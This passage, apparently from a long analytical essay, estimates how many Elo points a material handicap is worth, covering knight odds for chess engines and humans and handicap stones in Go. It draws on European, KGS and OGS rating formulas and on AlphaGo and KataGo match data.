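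If shallow engines rarely give material back, a missing piece should hurt their results more than those of weak humans. Hintze could then be right about shallow Stockfish and Kaufman right about children and club players.

Evidence from human games supports this distinction. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) limited Stockfish to 15 depths and tested how often each version predicted the move a human had played. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Reducing the depth weakened the engine without making it choose a beginner's moves.

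Stockfish's skill levels had a similar problem. Even level 0 was too strong for many beginners, according to a change note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135* (2015). *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports that the engine can beat a good club player by examining fewer than 1,000 positions per move. Converting engine ratings to human ones adds more uncertainty because, as *Giraffe* (2015) explains, engines have played too few games against officially rated humans to connect the two scales accurately.

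Stockfish also plays unusually when its search is shallow. Schröder played Stockfish 8 against ProDeo, a much weaker program in normal games, with both searching to the same depth. ProDeo scored 45% at depth 1, 92% at depth 4 and 30% at depth 12. Stockfish ignores most moves so that it can search the rest more deeply, which makes it play worse when it has to stop after a few plies. In ProDeo's matches against itself, going from depth 1 to depth 2 added 429 points, compared with 23 for Stockfish 9. Hintze might have found a different trend with another engine.

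Kaufman showed in 2020 how much the method of weakening an engine can matter. Arasan 14 and Stockfish 11, the latter weakened to skill level 10, were equally strong in normal chess, with a score of 136 to 135 in their match. Komodo 14 then played each of them but started a knight down. It beat Arasan by 146 rating points but lost to the weakened Stockfish by 40, so the two engines differed by 186 points in how well they used the same handicap.

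Kaufman attributed part of the difference to a contempt setting that made Stockfish more likely to exchange pieces, and part to its better evaluation of positions. The type of error also mattered, so we cannot work out what a knight is worth to an engine from its rating alone. Stockfish's skill setting causes many small mistakes, worth up to a pawn, but no huge blunders. Komodo's own skill levels weaken its search and sometimes cause mistakes large enough to lose even with an extra piece.

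### Why a bishop and a pawn cost more than a rook

At every depth, removing a bishop and a pawn lowered the rating more than removing a rook, which surprised Hintze. On the usual count, the bishop and pawn are together worth four points and the rook five, and Hintze knew of no set of piece values that ranked the bishop and pawn above the rook.

Kaufman's 2025 values for the starting position make the ranking seem less strange. They put a rook only about one pawn above a knight, and a bishop is usually worth at least as much as a knight, so a bishop and a pawn should roughly equal a rook at the start of a game. A small difference in either direction would not be surprising.

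This is mildly reassuring about the games themselves. The conversion stretches and compresses the rating scale, but it should not change the order of two handicaps unless the polynomial changes direction. The order of the pieces is therefore better evidence than the number of rating points each one is worth.

The random starting positions could still affect the order, since a rook may begin on a more useful square than the corner. They could also affect the size of a handicap. In Schröder's knight-odds matches, Kaufman estimated that a new set of starting positions helped the receivers by about 273 rating points.

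### Later evidence and a better test

*Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* has not been updated since April 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated its experiment. The closest later work measures a much smaller advantage, that of moving first. Flick and colleagues had Stockfish play itself at three presets and estimated White's expected score at 53.4%, 53.0% and 51.8%, from weakest to strongest. By these estimates, the first move is worth 24 rating points at the weakest preset and 13 at the strongest, while draws rise from 1% to 16%.

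This fits Hintze's explanation about draws, but the estimates assume that draws were equally common in both halves of the study. In a smaller repeat on another computer, draws no longer rose steadily with strength, and the advantage of moving first was too uncertain to show a trend. Schröder's much larger collection shows the opposite trend. In its fast games between engines, White scored 55.5% when the engines were rated 2,800 or more and 57.2% when they were rated 3,400 or more, so White's advantage rose from 38 rating points to 50.

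The closest check for a knight handicap comes from changing the thinking time. Schröder had Stockfish 11 give a knight to Arasan 22 and increased the time for both engines eightfold. Arasan's score rose from 50% to 62.5%, equivalent to 89 rating points. This suggests that the knight became more valuable as play improved, but much of the gain may have had nothing to do with the knight, because weaker engines often gain more from extra time even without a handicap. On one rating list, an older version of Arasan gained 57 points with five times as much time, while Stockfish 9 gained only 5.

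A researcher could use Hintze's own games to measure a handicap's rating value more directly. In some of them, the engine plays at depth 12 without a knight against every depth with all its pieces, so the researcher could find which depth scores 50% against the handicapped engine. A long match without a handicap would then measure the rating gap between that depth and depth 12. Repeating this for every depth would avoid the simulated tournament, the presets and the polynomial. Hintze planned to release his code once a journal had accepted the paper.

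That would settle the trend for Stockfish, but a test of human chess needs players who make human mistakes. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program trained to imitate how people move, think and resign. Two copies of Allie at the same rating could play each other, one without a knight. With 1,000 games at each level and a score near 85%, the standard error would be about 15 rating points. But Allie learned mostly from fast online games, and it might not react to a missing knight as a person would.

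The most convincing experiment would use people. A chess site could pair volunteers with equal ratings, remove a knight from one side at random and record the results at each rating level. Under Kaufman's quadratic rule, the player with the extra knight should score about 67% when both are rated 1,000 and 95% when both are rated 2,000. If Hintze's trend also applies to humans, that score should instead decrease as the players' ratings rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

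## What a handicap stone is worth to weak and strong Go players

Unlike chess players, who rarely record their odds games, Go players use handicaps all the time, and federations and websites have kept the results of hundreds of thousands of these games. In their rating systems, a stone is worth more Elo points to strong players than to weak ones, which is the trend Kaufman described for chess. The size of the difference varies from system to system.

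Level games (games without a handicap) between players one rank apart give the width of a rank in Elo points. This equals the value of a stone only if a stone makes up for a one-rank difference at every level, and only handicap games can show whether it does. If a stone made up for only half a rank among beginners, it would be worth only half the width of their ranks.

### The current European formula

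The European Go Federation changed its formula in April 2021. Its secretary, Lorenz Trippel, announced the change in an email that appears in jlt and gennan's *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, a forum thread. The source code of docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, a software library for ratings, contains the new formula:

β(r) = −7 × ln(3,300 − r)

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(β(opponent) − β(player)))

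Here r is a rating on the European scale, where 1 dan is 2,100 and each rank covers 100 points. Take a player rated 2,100 against one rated 2,000. The difference between their β values is 7 × ln(1,300/1,200), or 0.560. The stronger player's odds of winning are e^0.560, or 1.75 to 1, which gives an expected score of 63.7%. The inverse Elo formula turns that into 97 points. The same steps at other levels give:

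| Ratings | Ranks | Stronger player's expected score | Elo width of the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −900 and −800 | 30 and 29 kyu | 54.2% | 29 |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 11 and 10 kyu | 57.7% | 54 |
| 2,000 and 2,100 | 1 kyu and 1 dan | 63.7% | 97 |
| 2,600 and 2,700 | 6 and 7 dan | 74.6% | 187 |

A rank near the top of the amateur scale therefore covers about 3.5 times as many rating points as one at 11 kyu. The 30 kyu row is the least reliable because the federation rated nobody below 20 kyu until the 2021 change, so there was little data to fit the formula to at that level.

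The revision kept the old handicap rule, so the first stone adds 50 points to the receiver's rating and each further stone adds 100. In one of the library's test cases, a player rated 1,000 has a 27.3% chance of beating one rated 1,300, and one stone raises that to 30.5%. The stone is therefore worth 27 Elo points, half the width of a rank at that level.

The equal-player value follows from the same rule:

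| Both players rated | One stone | Two stones | Four stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 (10 kyu) | 28 | 86 | 211 |
| 2,100 (1 dan) | 52 | 162 | 419 |
| 2,700 (7 dan) | 106 | 350 | 1,065 |

With four stones, a 10 kyu should score 77% against another 10 kyu, while a 7 dan should beat another 7 dan in more than 99% of games. The break-even gap again depends on whether a player gives or receives the stones. A 1 dan who receives two stones breaks even against a player rated 2,250, who is 162 Elo points stronger. A 1 dan who gives two stones breaks even against a player rated 1,950, who is 143 Elo points weaker.

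According to the description of the older formula in the European Go Database, the federation's archive of results, the trend occurs because stronger players are more consistent. Kaufman's argument about blunders in chess is similar.

### A ceiling at 13 dan

The formula stops working at 3,300, where 3,300 − r is zero and has no logarithm. Ranks span more Elo points as they approach that rating. The step from 3,100 to 3,200 is worth 843 Elo points, and the step from 3,200 to 3,300 is infinite, so a player at 3,300 would always beat anyone rated lower.

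A rating of 3,300 on the European scale is 13 dan. In a post quoted by betterlife, gennan (Dave de Vos, who did the statistical work behind the new formula) took this to be roughly the level of perfect play. He estimated that a perfect player could give five or six stones to a top European and three or four to a world champion.

Those figures are just the distance to the ceiling. He places a world champion at about 10 dan, or 3,000, and 300 points are worth 3.5 stones. With four stones, the champion's adjusted rating would be 3,350, and the formula would give no answer. A program using it would need a separate rule for such a game. The limit still makes sense in principle, because no number of rating points can make up for a handicap that guarantees the receiver a win.

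The position of the ceiling is much less certain than its existence. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) first recommended β = −6 × ln(3,200 − r), which puts the limit at 12 dan. The two versions give nearly the same results for most players:

| Ratings | Older formula | Version of 2020 | Current formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 112 | 48 | 54 |
| 2,000 and 2,100 | 165 | 91 | 97 |
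| 2,600 and 2,700 | 232 | 190 | 187 |
| 3,000 and 3,100 | 248 | 722 | 493 |

The two recent versions differ by 3 Elo points at 6 dan, where the federation still has games to compare, but by more than 200 at 10 dan. It is hard to distinguish the two ceilings using game results up to 7 dan, so the current one is weak evidence about perfect play.

### The formula it replaced

The older formula, in use from 1998, had no ceiling. Leaving out a small correction for the gradual loss of points from the system, it gave the weaker player an expected score of

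1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where D is the rating difference and a depends on the weaker player's rating. The federation set a at 200 for a 20 kyu and lowered it by 5 for every 100 rating points, down to 70 at 2,700. Beyond that it stayed at 70. One rank is 17,372/a Elo points wide, which makes 87 points at 20 kyu and 248 from 7 dan upwards.

Both formulas therefore have the same trend, but the older one made ranks much wider, and the results of real games did not support it. In 2017, gennan, in *Revised European go ratings*, compared its predictions for a player rated 2,100 with the win rates in the federation's own database:

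| Opponent's rating | Older prediction | Observed | Current formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 71% | about 60% | 64% |
| 2,200 | 26% | about 35% | 35% |

The current formula fits the games against stronger opponents well but still slightly overestimates the win rate against weaker ones. The observed win rates imply that a rank is about 70 Elo points wide below a rating of 2,100 and about 108 points wide above it, much narrower than the older formula's 165 to 174.

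Correcting the predictions also made the trend steeper. Between ratings of 1,000 and 2,600, the width of a rank roughly doubled under the older formula, but it grows by a factor of 3.5 under the current one. The commission describes an even steeper trend in the data, with a 5 dan having about a 20% chance of beating someone one rank stronger and a 30 kyu close to 50%. The current formula gives 28% and 46%. The commission's figure for 5 dan is closer to the 22% in the older table, so it may have come from there.

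The revision changed the ratings as well as the predictions. According to Trippel's email, a 1 kyu player's rating rose from 1,992 to 2,068, some weaker players gained up to 140 points, and the strongest dan players' ratings hardly changed. The commission had concluded that ratings were losing value over time, so that someone who was 2 dan in 2000 might be 1 dan in 2020 without playing any worse. The gap between a kyu player and a strong dan player may therefore be a full rank smaller in the new ratings. Comparisons of European estimates from before and after 2021 have to allow for this.

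### The factor k on KGS

KGS, a Go server, uses a similar formula. According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, player A's chance of beating player B in a level game is

1 / (1 + e^(k × (rank of B − rank of A)))

The KGS rating system lowers White's rank by one for each handicap stone. One rank is worth 173.7 × k Elo points. KGS says that k varies with the players' strength but doesn't give its values. Go players often quote 0.85 for weak players and 1.3 for strong ones, which would make a rank worth about 148 and 226 Elo points, respectively.

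An example from uPWarrior in *Oddities in KGS ranking system* supports the higher value. It gives the expected results when a 7 dan gives a handicap to a 2 dan. With five stones and 6.5 points of komi in Black's favour to make up for the missing half stone, each player has a 50% chance of winning. A sixth stone raises Black's chance to 79%, which corresponds to a k of 1.32 and makes that stone worth 230 Elo points.

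uPWarrior doubted that a single stone could change the result that much, and thought that each further stone should add less than the one before. KGS also suspects that the effect of a large handicap is not strictly linear. These are predicted win rates, so they show how the server calculates ranks and not what happened in games between 7 dans and 2 dans.

One set of actual results points to a similar figure. In *Correct handicap, winning probabilities and komi* (2011), typohh counted 870 KGS games in which players two ranks apart used two stones. White won 64.9% of them, which is equivalent to a lead of 107 Elo points. If two stones offset 1.5 ranks, the remaining half rank is worth those 107 points and a full rank is worth 214, which corresponds to a k of 1.23.

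The games support a high value of k for KGS players in general, but they cannot show that k rises with skill, because typohh did not separate them by rank. The only evidence for such a rise is the server's own statement that k depends on strength, and no comparable example supports the lower value of 0.85.

### The logarithm on the Online Go Server

The Online Go Server (OGS), another large Go site, rates its members with Glicko-2, a system whose points are the same size as Elo points when both ratings are well established. It then converts each rating to a rank. The conversion since January 2021, given in OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021), is

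rank = 23.15 × ln(rating / 525)

On this scale, 0 is 30 kyu and 30 is 1 dan. Moving up one rank multiplies the rating by e^(1/23.15), or 1.044, so each rank covers 4.4% of the rating. That is 44 points at a rating of 1,000 (around 15 kyu) and 88 points at 2,000 (a strong 1 dan).

Because the conversion is logarithmic, the width of a rank doubles whenever the rating doubles, whatever the two constants are. OGS chose the constants by running simulations on its entire history of games and looking for a conversion that gave Black a similar win rate in handicap games at every rank. If a stone had been worth the same number of rating points to everyone, a conversion with equal steps should have worked better than a logarithm. OGS had also tried several alternatives in 2020 and found none notably better than the logarithm it already used.

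OGS also chose the constants to place its low dan ranks between those of the European and American federations, and to spread out a large group of weak players who were stuck at 25 kyu. The earlier conversion, 31.25 × ln(rating / 850), made each rank 3.3% of the rating. The new constants widened a rank at a rating of 2,000 from 65 points to 88, although the way people played had not changed.

Pratesi, in *The Go Ranking System of Robert Ryder*, had already objected to treating ranks and Elo intervals as proportional and preferred a logarithmic relationship. The European and OGS formulas both use logarithms. On the European scale, the width of a rank grows towards infinity as ratings approach 3,300, while on OGS it grows by the same percentage with each rank and has no limit.

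### Black's win rate in handicap games

OGS has also published its handicap game results by rank. The table below, from its *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020), covers 19×19 games that ended by resignation or scoring, in which both players had reasonably stable ratings and the handicap suited their ranks. Each entry is Black's win rate, with the number of games in brackets.

| Ranks | Level games | One stone | Two stones | Three stones |
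|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–26 kyu | 48.4% (1,504) | 42.9% (212) | 39.2% (227) | 34.3% (67) |
| 25–21 kyu | 45.9% (18,333) | 40.9% (4,517) | 40.0% (4,083) | 41.2% (857) |
| 20–16 kyu | 47.3% (98,224) | 42.4% (20,335) | 41.3% (14,927) | 42.2% (4,369) |
| 15–11 kyu | 49.0% (235,420) | 43.5% (40,980) | 43.3% (26,238) | 45.5% (10,026) |
| 10–6 kyu | 49.6% (344,796) | 45.0% (45,871) | 46.3% (23,862) | 47.3% (9,851) |
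| 5–1 kyu | 49.7% (245,545) | 44.8% (17,596) | 44.7% (8,277) | 41.8% (3,881) |
| 1–5 dan | 49.2% (33,502) | 42.6% (2,086) | 47.5% (1,100) | 47.5% (589) |
| 6 dan and above | 48.9% (1,585) | 54.1% (181) | 70.0% (50) | 76.9% (26) |

In nearly every group, Black wins fewer than half of the handicap games, so the stones do not fully offset the rank gap. Over all ranks, Black won 43.9% of games with one stone, 43.9% with two and 45.0% with three, while OGS had predicted about 49% each time. The shortfall hardly changes with the number of stones, which suggests that it comes mainly from the first one. If every stone were worth less than a rank, Black would do worse with three stones than with one. OGS also gives one stone only for each full rank of difference, which favours White when the gap includes a fraction of a rank.

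The results with one and three stones can also be used to estimate what an additional stone is worth. Among 10–6 kyu players, Black's win rate rises from 45.0% to 47.3%, an improvement of 16 Elo points over two stones, or 8 per stone. Each stone comes with an opponent who is one rank stronger, and under the conversion of 2020 a rank in the middle of this group was 56 points wide. The additional stone therefore made up for those 56 points and added another 8, for a total of 64. The other groups work out as follows:

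| Ranks | Width of a rank | Change in Black's result per added stone | Value of an added stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–21 kyu | 35 | +1 | 36 |
| 20–16 kyu | 41 | −1 | 40 |
| 15–11 kyu | 48 | +7 | 55 |
| 10–6 kyu | 56 | +8 | 64 |
| 5–1 kyu | 66 | −11 | 55 |
| 1–5 dan | 77 | +17 | 94 |

The standard error is about 7 points in the first row, 8 in the last and 2 or 3 in between. The value drops from the 10–6 kyu group to the 5–1 kyu group by more than chance would likely produce, but it rises overall.

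Most of that rise comes from the widths, which depend on the site's formula. The handicap games could have contradicted the rise, but they did not. Between one stone and three, Black's win rate stayed at 41% among 25–21 kyu players and rose from 43% to 47.5% among 1–5 dan players. If an added stone were worth 55 Elo points to everyone, the win rate should have risen to 47% in the weaker group and fallen to 37% in the stronger one.

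The estimate relies on ratings affected by a programming error, which OGS discovered a few months later. The error had made one term in the rating code about 30 times too large since OGS adopted Glicko-2, so members' ranks fluctuated more than they should have. After correcting the error and changing the conversion, OGS found that Black won about 43.3% of handicap games across most ranks. It put the comparable European figure for one stone at 42–43%.

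### The weakest and strongest players

Handicaps are least predictable at the two ends of the scale. OGS found that Black won unexpectedly often in handicap games between 30 and 25 kyu, although the full-board results with up to three stones show the opposite. No version of the conversion removed the irregularity. OGS suggests that White players at this level do not yet know how to play against a handicap and are intimidated by a board full of black stones, and that blunders matter more than a few extra stones. It therefore considered automatically giving these players fewer stones or none.

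Among players of 6 dan and above, Black won 70% of games with two stones and 77% with three. Taken at face value, a stone there is worth much more than a rank. But OGS also separated the games by speed, and the excess comes entirely from blitz:

| Players of 6 dan and above | One stone | Two stones | Three stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 64.8% (105) | 75.6% (41) | 88.9% (18) |
| Games at ordinary speed | 39.5% (76) | 44.4% (9) | 50.0% (8) |

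At ordinary speed, Black won less than half of the 93 games, as at other ranks. The blitz results may depend on a few accounts that played each other repeatedly. In the comments on the analysis, someone who ran strong programs on the site complained that cheats used low-ranked accounts to take rating points from those programs. These games are a poor basis for judging what a stone is worth to the best players.

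### Do European stones cancel European ranks?

The European database contains nearly 100,000 handicap games, more than a tenth of its total. In these games, gennan found that each side won close to 50% when the handicap matched the rating gap, counting the first stone as half a stone. This seemed to hold for all ratings and handicaps, though he could not claim it "with great confidence" because the data were sparse and noisy.

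He found that the stones matched the ratings even though the older formula's predictions for level games were wrong by about ten percentage points. He thought they matched because of how players enter the system. Players who are new or have quickly improved declare their own rank, and the federation sets their rating to match. Many kyu players probably know their rank from handicap games at their club, so their declarations keep realigning the ratings with stones, whatever the formula predicts.

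This makes the agreement between stones and ranks partly circular, but not the Elo trend. Players space their ranks by handicap, and the results of games without a handicap then show how often the stronger player wins across each one-rank gap. That win rate could have been the same 60% at every rank. In the European data it rises with rank, so two stones make up for a larger Elo gap between dan players than between beginners.

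According to Sensei's Library's *Probability of Win* (2020), a separate analysis of European handicap games from 1996 to 2018, Black should win 45% of games with a full handicap at any rank. The actual rates for players of 10, 13 and 15 kyu changed substantially over the years. A model that the same analyst fitted to level games in 2010 worked down to 16 kyu. By 2020, results no longer matched it from 8 kyu downwards, and the share of players below 12 kyu had doubled to about 30%. The estimated value of a stone among weak players therefore depends partly on which years are included.

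Current formulas also make different predictions about a full handicap. The European formula predicts that a player who gets one stone against someone a rank stronger will win 46% of games at 11 kyu, 42% at 1 dan and 36% at 6 dan, because half a rank is worth more Elo points at higher ranks. Black's results with one stone on OGS do not fall steadily as rank rises. They are lowest among 25–21 kyu players and, excluding the few games at 6 dan and above, highest among 10–6 kyu players. However, Black also does badly in even games at the weakest ranks, which suggests that something other than the handicap lowers the results there.

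### Unreliable ranks can imitate the trend

Inaccurate ratings make ranks look narrower than they are. If a player rated 10 kyu could really be anywhere from 7 to 13 kyu, results against players rated 9 kyu will be close to even, however much one rank matters. If weak players' ranks were less accurate than strong players', this alone would make the Elo width of a rank appear to rise with skill. The commission accepted that grades become "less precise" as players get weaker, and a beginner who improves between tournaments will often have an outdated rating.

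Gennan's work contains some evidence against this explanation. In his revised ratings for 2009, the ratings of players who declared a given rank had about the same spread at every level, roughly 160 points wide at half the height of the distribution curve. If beginners' ranks were much less accurate, their spread should have been wider. The test is incomplete, because a declared rank and a calculated rating can both be out of date, but the result makes it less likely that poor ratings account for a threefold difference.

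A cleaner method would compare games between the same two people at different handicaps, so that an error in their ranks affects both results equally. Ootakamoku (2013), in *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities*, proposed doing this with high-dan games on KGS. A study of how a stone's value changes with skill would need the same comparison for kyu players.

### Three different sizes of rank

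The absolute values differ much more than the trends, so much that they cannot all measure the value of the same stone. Between 2 dan and 7 dan, the average width of a rank is 147 Elo points under the European formula and 97 under the current OGS conversion, while uPWarrior's example from KGS implies 230.

One reason is that the ranks differ. OGS projected that its 1 dan would be 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American one. A participant in *Revised European go ratings* noted that on Tygem, an Asian server, even the size of a rank differs from that on other scales. The systems also rate different kinds of games. The European federation leaves out fast games because their results are less consistent, while OGS rates everything from blitz to games that last for weeks. How quickly a system updates its ratings also affects how closely they follow a player's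 real strength.

The European federation fitted its curve to win rates but chose a formula with a ceiling, OGS adjusted its constants until handicap results looked even, and KGS judged changes by how well they predicted games. In uPWarrior's thread, someone who had worked on the KGS system recalled removing a more complex method because it predicted results no better. Comparing ranks within one pool avoids most of these differences. Between 11 kyu and 6 dan, the width of a rank grows by a factor of 3.5 in Europe and 2 on OGS. If the usual values of k are right, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 on KGS.

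## What a stone is worth to Go programs above human level

European ratings include few games above 7 dan, but Go programs now play better than the best professionals. DeepMind reported ratings and handicap results for several versions of its program AlphaGo. These results imply that a stone is worth roughly 150 to 450 Elo points. The highest values are for the strongest programs, whose ratings are also the least reliable.

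### Four stones from the first AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the best earlier programs, with five seconds per move. They anchored the rating scale to the European champion Fan Hui, rated 2,908. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890 and won 494 of its 495 level games against other programs. When its opponents received four handicap stones, AlphaGo won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

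Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 without handicap stones, 961 points below AlphaGo. AlphaGo won 77% of the handicap games, which is equivalent to a lead of 210 points. The stones reduced AlphaGo's lead from 961 points to 210, so they were worth 751 points.

Dividing the handicap's rating value by four would understate the value of each stone. AlphaGo's value network, the part that estimates who is winning, was trained only on games with a komi of 7.5, so White kept the full komi in the handicap games. Black's first stone therefore replaced the normal first move, and only the other three were free moves. Under the usual rules, a four-stone handicap counts as 3.5 free moves.

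| Odds receiver | Rating | Gap to AlphaGo | AlphaGo's score | Gap implied by score | Value of four stones | Per free move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 961 | 77% | 210 | 751 | 250 |
| Zen | 1,888 | 1,002 | 86% | 315 | 687 | 229 |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 1,592 | 99% | 798 | 794 | 265 |

The Pachi row is nearly useless because the score is so close to 100%. For Crazy Stone, the 95% interval for the score runs from 69% to 84%, so the four stones are worth between 673 and 822 points. The 961-point gap between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone is also uncertain, because AlphaGo won practically every level game between them and their ratings therefore depend on results against other players, including weakened versions of AlphaGo.

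DeepMind made those weakened versions by switching off parts of the program to see how much each contributed. Some of them played the same opponent with and without the four stones, and the difference between the two scores measures the value of the handicap more directly, without any ratings. The table includes every pair in which the AlphaGo version won between 50% and 90% of its level games and at least 1% of its handicap games.

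| AlphaGo version | Opponent | Level games | Giving four stones | Value of four stones | Per free move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move-choosing network only, no search | Pachi | 55% | 35% | 142 | 47 |
| Simulated games only | Pachi | 78% | 32% | 351 | 117 |
| Value network only | Pachi | 87% | 13% | 660 | 220 |
| Without simulated games | Zen | 84% | 25% | 479 | 160 |
| Without simulated games | Crazy Stone | 74% | 12% | 528 | 176 |
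| Without the move-choosing network | Crazy Stone | 80% | 15% | 542 | 181 |

The results against Pachi vary widely, and the 660 has a margin of error of about 300 points. The other two are much more precise, and both are lower than any result in the bottom half of the table, where both players were stronger. This suggests that a stone is worth more at higher skill, although a network that plays without search may handle a handicap differently from a normal program.

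Silver and colleagues also rated each program with four stones as a separate player. Four stones raised the ratings of Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi by 597, 525 and 458 points, or 199, 175 and 153 per free move. These figures are based on games against many more opponents, but they match AlphaGo's own results poorly. Crazy Stone's rating with the stones was 2,526, which implies that AlphaGo should have won 89% of their games, but it won 77%.

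### Three stones between later versions

At a summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, AlphaGo project leader David Silver described handicap tests between successive versions of the program, according to Andy Okun's report of the talk. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten Fan Hui, could give four stones to the programs Crazy Stone or Zen. AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol, could give three stones to AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

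*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. AlphaGo Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee was therefore 1,119 points, or 373 for each of the three stones. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi had already calculated 366 points per stone by reading the ratings off a slide from the talk.

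The exact value of a stone depends on the komi. According to pookpooi, Silver said these games were played without komi, in which case three stones count as two and a half. If White kept the komi, as in 2016, they count as two.

| Stronger and weaker version | Rating gap | Divided by 3 | Without komi (2.5) | With full komi (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 198 | 238 | 298 |
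| AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 373 | 448 | 560 |

If DeepMind tested both pairs in the same way, a stone was worth 1.9 times as much in the second pair as in the first, whichever column is right.

The reports of the talk don't include the scores at three stones. The calculation assumes that they were close to 50%, but they may have been higher. DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Fan could give Crazy Stone and Zen four stones presumably refers to the 2016 matches, in which AlphaGo won 77% and 86% of the games. If AlphaGo Master also won 77% of its games at three stones, the gap shrinks by 210 points, and a stone without komi is worth 364 points instead of 448.

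Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily convert into human handicaps. According to Okun, professionals at the event suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slack moves when it is ahead, so a version that receives three stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up. The day before the talk, for example, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by only half a point. A human professional with three stones would probably guard the lead more carefully. If so, AlphaGo Master could be three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee in DeepMind's tests but still be unable to give three stones to a human of AlphaGo Lee's strength.

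### The value of a pass to KataGo

KataGo, which is also well above human level, estimates the value of a move directly. In *Strength as error distribution*, lightvector quotes a post in which gennan used KataGo to evaluate an empty board with a komi of 7.5. It gave Black a 44% chance of winning. When Black passed, giving White a free move, the chance fell to 6.2%. In Elo points, Black went from 42 behind to 472 behind, so the move was worth 430.

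This is a prediction, not a match result. KataGo's developer, lightvector, explained that it reflects the conditions of the program's training games, equivalent to examining perhaps 300 or 400 positions per move. He expected Black's chances after the pass to fall a little further with the longer searches typical of matches. If so, the same free move would be worth more than 430 points to a stronger version of the program.

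A similar prediction exists for a much weaker player. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu et al., 2017) describes a network trained to estimate the winner at many values of komi at once. On an empty board, it gave Black about a 50% chance of winning at a komi of 7.5 and 63% at 0.5. That seven-point difference in komi is worth 92 Elo points and equals about half a stone, so a whole stone is worth about 185 Elo points. The network had learned from the games of a program that chose moves without search and beat Pachi, an amateur 2 dan on KGS, in 70% of games. The predicted value of a stone more than doubles between that level and KataGo's.

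Actual matches with altered komi are rarer. In *SAI* (2019), strong networks played themselves on a 9×9 board while one side gave up more and more points. As White they still won a fair share of games when giving up six points, but as Black they won less than 2% when giving up four. A 2% score corresponds to a deficit of 676 Elo points. Part of that deficit may have existed even without the handicap, because the networks did much better as White. A small board also leaves little time to recover, so the result doesn't carry over to 19×19.

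The KataGo project added strong new networks to its site in March and April 2026, but nobody appears to have published handicap or komi matches between networks of that generation. Anyone with a good graphics card could check the figure of 430 by running a few hundred games at two or three values of komi.

### Why programs misplay handicap games

Most Go programs choose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning and ignore the margin. When White starts four stones behind, the estimates for all its moves are low and almost equal, so a program playing White only weakly favors moves that reduce the deficit. A program playing Black can give away points without noticeably lowering its estimated chance of winning. A program trained only on even games has also had little training on such lopsided positions.

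One remedy, dynamic komi, is to let the program pretend that the komi is different. If White is far behind, the program searches as though White had extra points, which brings the estimated chances back towards 50% and makes good moves stand out. It reduces the pretence as the game goes on. Wu and colleagues tested this by having their program, CGI, give stones to an older version of itself, with 250 games for each result:

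| Stones given | Score without dynamic komi | Lead in Elo points | Score with dynamic komi | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 250 | 83.2% | 278 |
| 1 | 74.0% | 182 | 80.0% | 241 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 57.2% | 50 |
| 3 | 30.4% | −144 | 41.6% | −59 |
| 4 | 10.8% | −367 | 18.4% | −259 |

Giving four stones under the usual rules lowered the program's rating by 616 points without dynamic komi and 537 with it. Dividing by 3.5 gives 176 and 153 points per stone. Without dynamic komi, White's poor handling of the handicap inflated the value of a stone by about 15%. AlphaGo did not use dynamic komi in 2016, so its figures may contain a similar error.

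Mistakes by the receiver can be much larger. In the 2020 forum thread *KataGo*, Vargo had KataGo give three stones to a copy of itself that examined only about 35 positions per move instead of 1,600. The stronger copy won 24 games to 11. Then lightvector released a version that, when given stones, treats its opponent as stronger and therefore plays more safely. When the weaker copy used that version and nothing else changed, it won 28 games to 7.

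Changing the receiver's style was worth 376 Elo points, almost as much as a stone. That effect is large even with a standard error of nearly 100 points, and it supports the professionals' explanation of AlphaGo's results. If AlphaGo Lee wasted part of its three-stone start against AlphaGo Master, a careful receiver would have needed fewer stones to make the games even, and each of those stones would have been worth more than 373 points.

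According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo generally copes better with handicaps than ELF and other programs trained like AlphaGo Zero, because it also plays to improve the score. But lightvector called KataGo's handling of risk in handicap games "still pretty basic". The strongest network in even games is also not always the best choice for handicap games. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that one network, apparently tuned for matches against other superhuman programs, may play poor moves when behind.

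### Ratings among related programs

Programs that learn from their own games have similar strengths and blind spots. If a new version corrects one mistake that the previous version makes in most games, it may win nearly every game between them, though it is hardly better against anyone else. After many such steps, ratings have risen by thousands of points.

*"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* describes an extreme case of this in a thought experiment. A program always plays the same perfect game against itself. For each move of that game, there is a copy that plays perfectly until that point and then makes a losing move. A copy that makes its losing move later always beats one that makes it earlier, so each copy is at least 400 points stronger than the one before. If the game lasts 200 moves, the ratings span 80,000 points, yet a human would probably lose to almost every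 one of these programs.

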